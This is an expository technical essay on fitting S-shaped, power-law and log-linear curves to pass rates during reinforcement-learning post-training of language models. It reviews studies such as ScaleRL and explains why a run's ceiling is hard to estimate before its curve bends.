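After pretraining, developers often improve a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The usual learning curve plots the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on problems kept out of training. The pass rate rises from a value that developers can measure before the run, can't exceed 1, and often levels off before the run ends.

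Reward levels off partly because common methods learn from differences between answers to the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a plateau as the point where training has reinforced nearly all the success the original model was capable of. It distinguishes this from a collapse, in which the answers to each problem become unanimous early. At a healthy plateau, the answers still vary, but their average reward has stopped rising.

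Reward curves also have few points. Measuring a pass rate means generating thousands of long answers, so a run of several thousand steps may yield fewer than a hundred measurements. When Zhao and colleagues tested curve fitters on public runs, the fitters improved on the last-value baseline much less for reward curves than for loss curves.

### A reward curve that is MMF

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R after compute C with

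R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the midpoint, where the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C^B and collecting terms gives

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) C^B/(C_mid^B + C^B) = (R₀ C_mid^B + A C^B)/(C_mid^B + C^B)

The S-shaped reward formula is the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin (MMF) curve, (ab + c x^d)/(b + x^d), with x = C, a = R₀, c = A, d = B and b = C_mid^B. It differs from a loss curve only in that it starts below its asymptote.

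The formula therefore has a power-law tail, as Khatri and colleagues note, and differs from an ordinary power law only in the early and middle parts of the run. If the starting reward is known, both formulas have three constants to fit, and the S-shaped one loses the freedom that let MMF produce almost any forecast in the earlier three-point example.

### Runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to compare training methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They trained on about 53,000 math problems, held back 1,000 for validation, and generated 16 answers to each validation problem every 100 steps. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up so that a falling rate could not distort the curves.

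They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, out of the fit because the pass rate rises almost linearly during that period before settling into the S-shape. They then tried ceilings from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 possible midpoints, and found the best steepness for each pair.

These are three of their forecasts. The last two columns follow from the printed constants and show how much of its total gain each run should have made:

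| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Forecast to | Midpoint | Ceiling | Gain made at cutoff | Gain made at horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2,542 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, larger batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10,909 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 4,242 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

In the graphs, the later measurements lie close to the extrapolated curves. Khatri and colleagues don't give a numerical error or compare the forecasts with a baseline that repeats the last value. That baseline would have been strong, because between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours on the largest run, the fitted curve rises by less than 5% of its total gain. The total gain can't be more than 0.645, so the rise is at most about 0.03. The run is impressive evidence that reinforcement learning can stay stable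 for that long, but it is only a mild test of the formula.

### The case against the power law

Khatri and colleagues prefer the S-shape for several reasons. Earlier studies had found that it suits bounded measures such as accuracy. Fitting a power law also requires dropping more early points, and the largest run had only about 75 points to fit.

Their strongest argument is that a power law overestimates the ceiling when the fit includes early data. The largest run was leveling off near 0.65, but the power law they fitted to it between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The ceiling was right only when they fitted late data alone, for example from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. This is expected if the curve is MMF, because only the tail of an MMF curve is a power law.

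The S-shaped formula gave a ceiling of 0.645 with either starting point, and when the fit included the whole run up to 50,000 GPU-hours. Fitting all 100,000 GPU-hours gave 0.655. The search limited the S-shaped formula's ceiling to at most 0.80, which ruled out the power law's worst error, but 0.645 is well inside the permitted range. Across three runs of the same recipe, the ceiling varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the group treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

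These fits show that the ceiling doesn't depend much on where the fit begins. They all extend to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, more than four times the midpoint, so they don't show how ending the fit early would affect the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the training recipe as much as on the model. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast may therefore no longer hold if the training method changes partway through the run.

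The formula also cannot predict a collapse, because it only rises when A is above R₀. A run using the recipe of the Chinese company DeepSeek became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), S-shaped curves fitted most runs, but for unstable ones the paper used the highest score reached as the ceiling, so those ceilings were not forecasts.

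### A power law without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used a pure power law. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, repeated each setup three times, and tested on 500 held-out problems. Their loss L is the share of wrong answers, or 1 minus the pass rate. For a model with N parameters and an amount X of data or compute,

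log L = −k(N) log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

The exponent k grows with model size but levels off at K_max. Fitting loss against data for the base models up to 32 billion parameters gives a K_max of 0.163 and an N₀ of 17 billion. With these values, doubling the data removes about 3% of the errors of a 7-billion-parameter model and 9% of those of a 72-billion-parameter model.

Tan and colleagues used the constants from the smaller models to predict how fast the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, would improve, and report that the forecast closely matched its curve. However, the formula doesn't specify how E depends on model size, so it predicts the slope of the larger model's line but not its height. Tan and colleagues also used the early steps of individual runs to forecast the rest.

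R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, was above 0.99 in both kinds of test, and also for Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each R² appears to cover all model sizes together. If so, the high values are less impressive, because the average loss was 0.94 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.44 for the largest, and a separate E for each model explains most of that difference whatever the exponent is.

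The formula also has no floor, so it predicts that with unlimited training every model would reach a perfect pass rate, even the smallest, which solved only 7% of the held-out problems after training. The missing floor mattered little over the range tested, but it would affect a forecast for a much longer run.

An appendix to the same paper uses a different formula, and this is the one that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of the steps:

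L = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N)/(1 + (D/D₀(N))^β)

D is the amount of data, and λ is the most that training can reduce the loss of a model of that size. For a given model, the first two terms add up to a constant floor, F. The curve is then also an MMF curve, with starting value F + λ, asymptote F, d = β and b = D₀^β. So the two groups arrived at the same shape, one for the pass rate and the other for the error.

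The fitted curves closely matched the remaining 70% of each run, with an R² of 0.995 for the five base models listed. If a run goes once through 50,000 problems, its first 30% covers 15,000, so these cutoffs also lay well past the midpoints D₀, which were between about 3,600 and 5,900 examples. In the appendix, the shared constants for the 72-billion-parameter model come from smaller models, but λ and D₀ come from the large model's own curve. This tests whether the shape carries over to a larger model, but it doesn't show that the result could have been predicted in advance.

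According to the appendix, a straight line on logarithmic axes can work for a while because it approximates the steep middle section of the S-shaped curve, where the slope at D₀ is (β/2)/(1 + 2F/λ). The line stops fitting later, when the true curve flattens.

Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times was about as good as using an equal total number of different problems, although 100 repeats led to overfitting. In this setting, steps and data were therefore nearly interchangeable as the horizontal axis for a while, which is not generally true of learning curves.

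### Tests and rivals from 2026

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped formula with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, R = R₀ + s log(C/C_ref), where s is the gain per unit of log C. They fitted both to two runs of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, one on math and the other on math and code. They used the first 200 steps for the fits and tested them up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

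Up to step 200, the two formulas fitted almost equally well. Across five benchmarks and two runs, their R² values never differed by more than 0.04, and the straight line fitted better in three of the ten cases despite having one fewer constant. After step 200, the math run stayed closer to the straight line. The other run leveled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted for several benchmarks and the average score, while the straight line overestimated by a growing margin. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for math.

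Cheng and colleagues derive both the S-shaped formula and the power law from one model of learning, in which training shifts a language model's choices toward reasoning strategies that work. Each formula approximates that process only over a limited range.

A similar curve describes AI agents that improve their work without any change to their weights. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, agents worked on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each. Their best score so far, averaged across tasks, followed the same formula with the starting value set to zero. A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted later average scores with a typical error below one point out of 100. The curves for single tasks were far more irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

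*EdgeBench* also fitted rival curves to the complete records. The S-shaped formula had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.404 for a Weibull curve and 0.717 for a straight line in log time. These data support a curve that bends, but they hardly show how quickly it levels off, because the Weibull curve approaches its limit faster than the S-shaped formula and fits almost as well.

### Estimating a ceiling before the bend

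When C is far below the midpoint, the S-shaped formula is approximately

R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B

Only the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B affects this early part, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint when the ratio is equal. No number of early measurements can distinguish the two.

Even data up to the midpoint may not be enough. Take these two curves, which both start at 0.3:

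- ceiling 0.6: 0.3 + 0.3/(1 + 10/C)
- ceiling 0.9: 0.3 + 0.6/(1 + (36.5/C)^0.826)

| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 100 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 0.6 | 0.327 | 0.350 | 0.386 | 0.433 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| Ceiling 0.9 | 0.329 | 0.350 | 0.383 | 0.433 | 0.453 | 0.527 | 0.718 | 0.900 |

The two curves differ by less than 0.004 up to C = 10, the midpoint of the first curve. Sampling noise alone can be that large in a pass rate of about 0.4 measured with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. At C = 100, ten times the cutoff, the two forecasts differ by 0.145.

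The upper limit of 1 helps only a little. It rules out impossible ceilings, but a model that solves a third of the problems could still have a ceiling anywhere between a third and 1. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the math run scored 35% on a coding benchmark at step 200. The fit covered only about 4,000 GPU-hours but placed the midpoint beyond a million. It also put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed, which shows that the data did not determine the ceiling.

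A more plausible ceiling can be just as uncertain. On the same benchmark, the run on math and code scored about 37% at step 200. Its fitted ceiling was 48.5% when the scores were plotted against GPU-hours, but 38.0% when the same scores were plotted against steps. Cheng and colleagues warn that their fitted values don't establish long-run ceilings.

The uncertainty about a ceiling is lopsided, because the ceiling can hardly be below scores the model has already reached. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found this when it fitted an exponential to how many steps ahead language models could reason. The lower end of each ceiling's range was well determined, but the upper end was not for the two models furthest from leveling off.

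Some checks don't detect this problem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fitted Khatri and colleagues' formula to the share of problems a system had solved so far. Randomly removing half of the points changed the fitted ceiling by only about 1%. But random removal leaves late points in the fit, so it doesn't test a forecast made early in the run. The paper treats such fits as a supplement to long runs.

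Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Few runs came close to leveling off, so they gave up estimating the ceiling for most runs and fitted a straight line in log C. The slope of the S-shaped curve against ln C is (A − R₀)Bq(1 − q), where q is the share of the gain made so far. This slope changes by only 16% between q = 0.3 and q = 0.7, so the middle of the curve is nearly straight. We can estimate the product (A − R₀)B from a line fitted there, but not the ceiling A.

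They predicted the height and slope of these lines from the model's size, its pretraining data and its loss after pretraining. When they left out one run at a time and supplied its measured pretraining loss, the typical error in pass rate was 0.010. The error rose to 0.048 when they left out all runs of the largest model size, 680 million parameters.

Only the models with 20 million parameters had runs long enough to estimate a ceiling, and their pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling well. This suggests that a forecaster could estimate a new run's ceiling before its curve bends, using finished runs that started from other versions of the model. So far the evidence comes from one small model size and one game.
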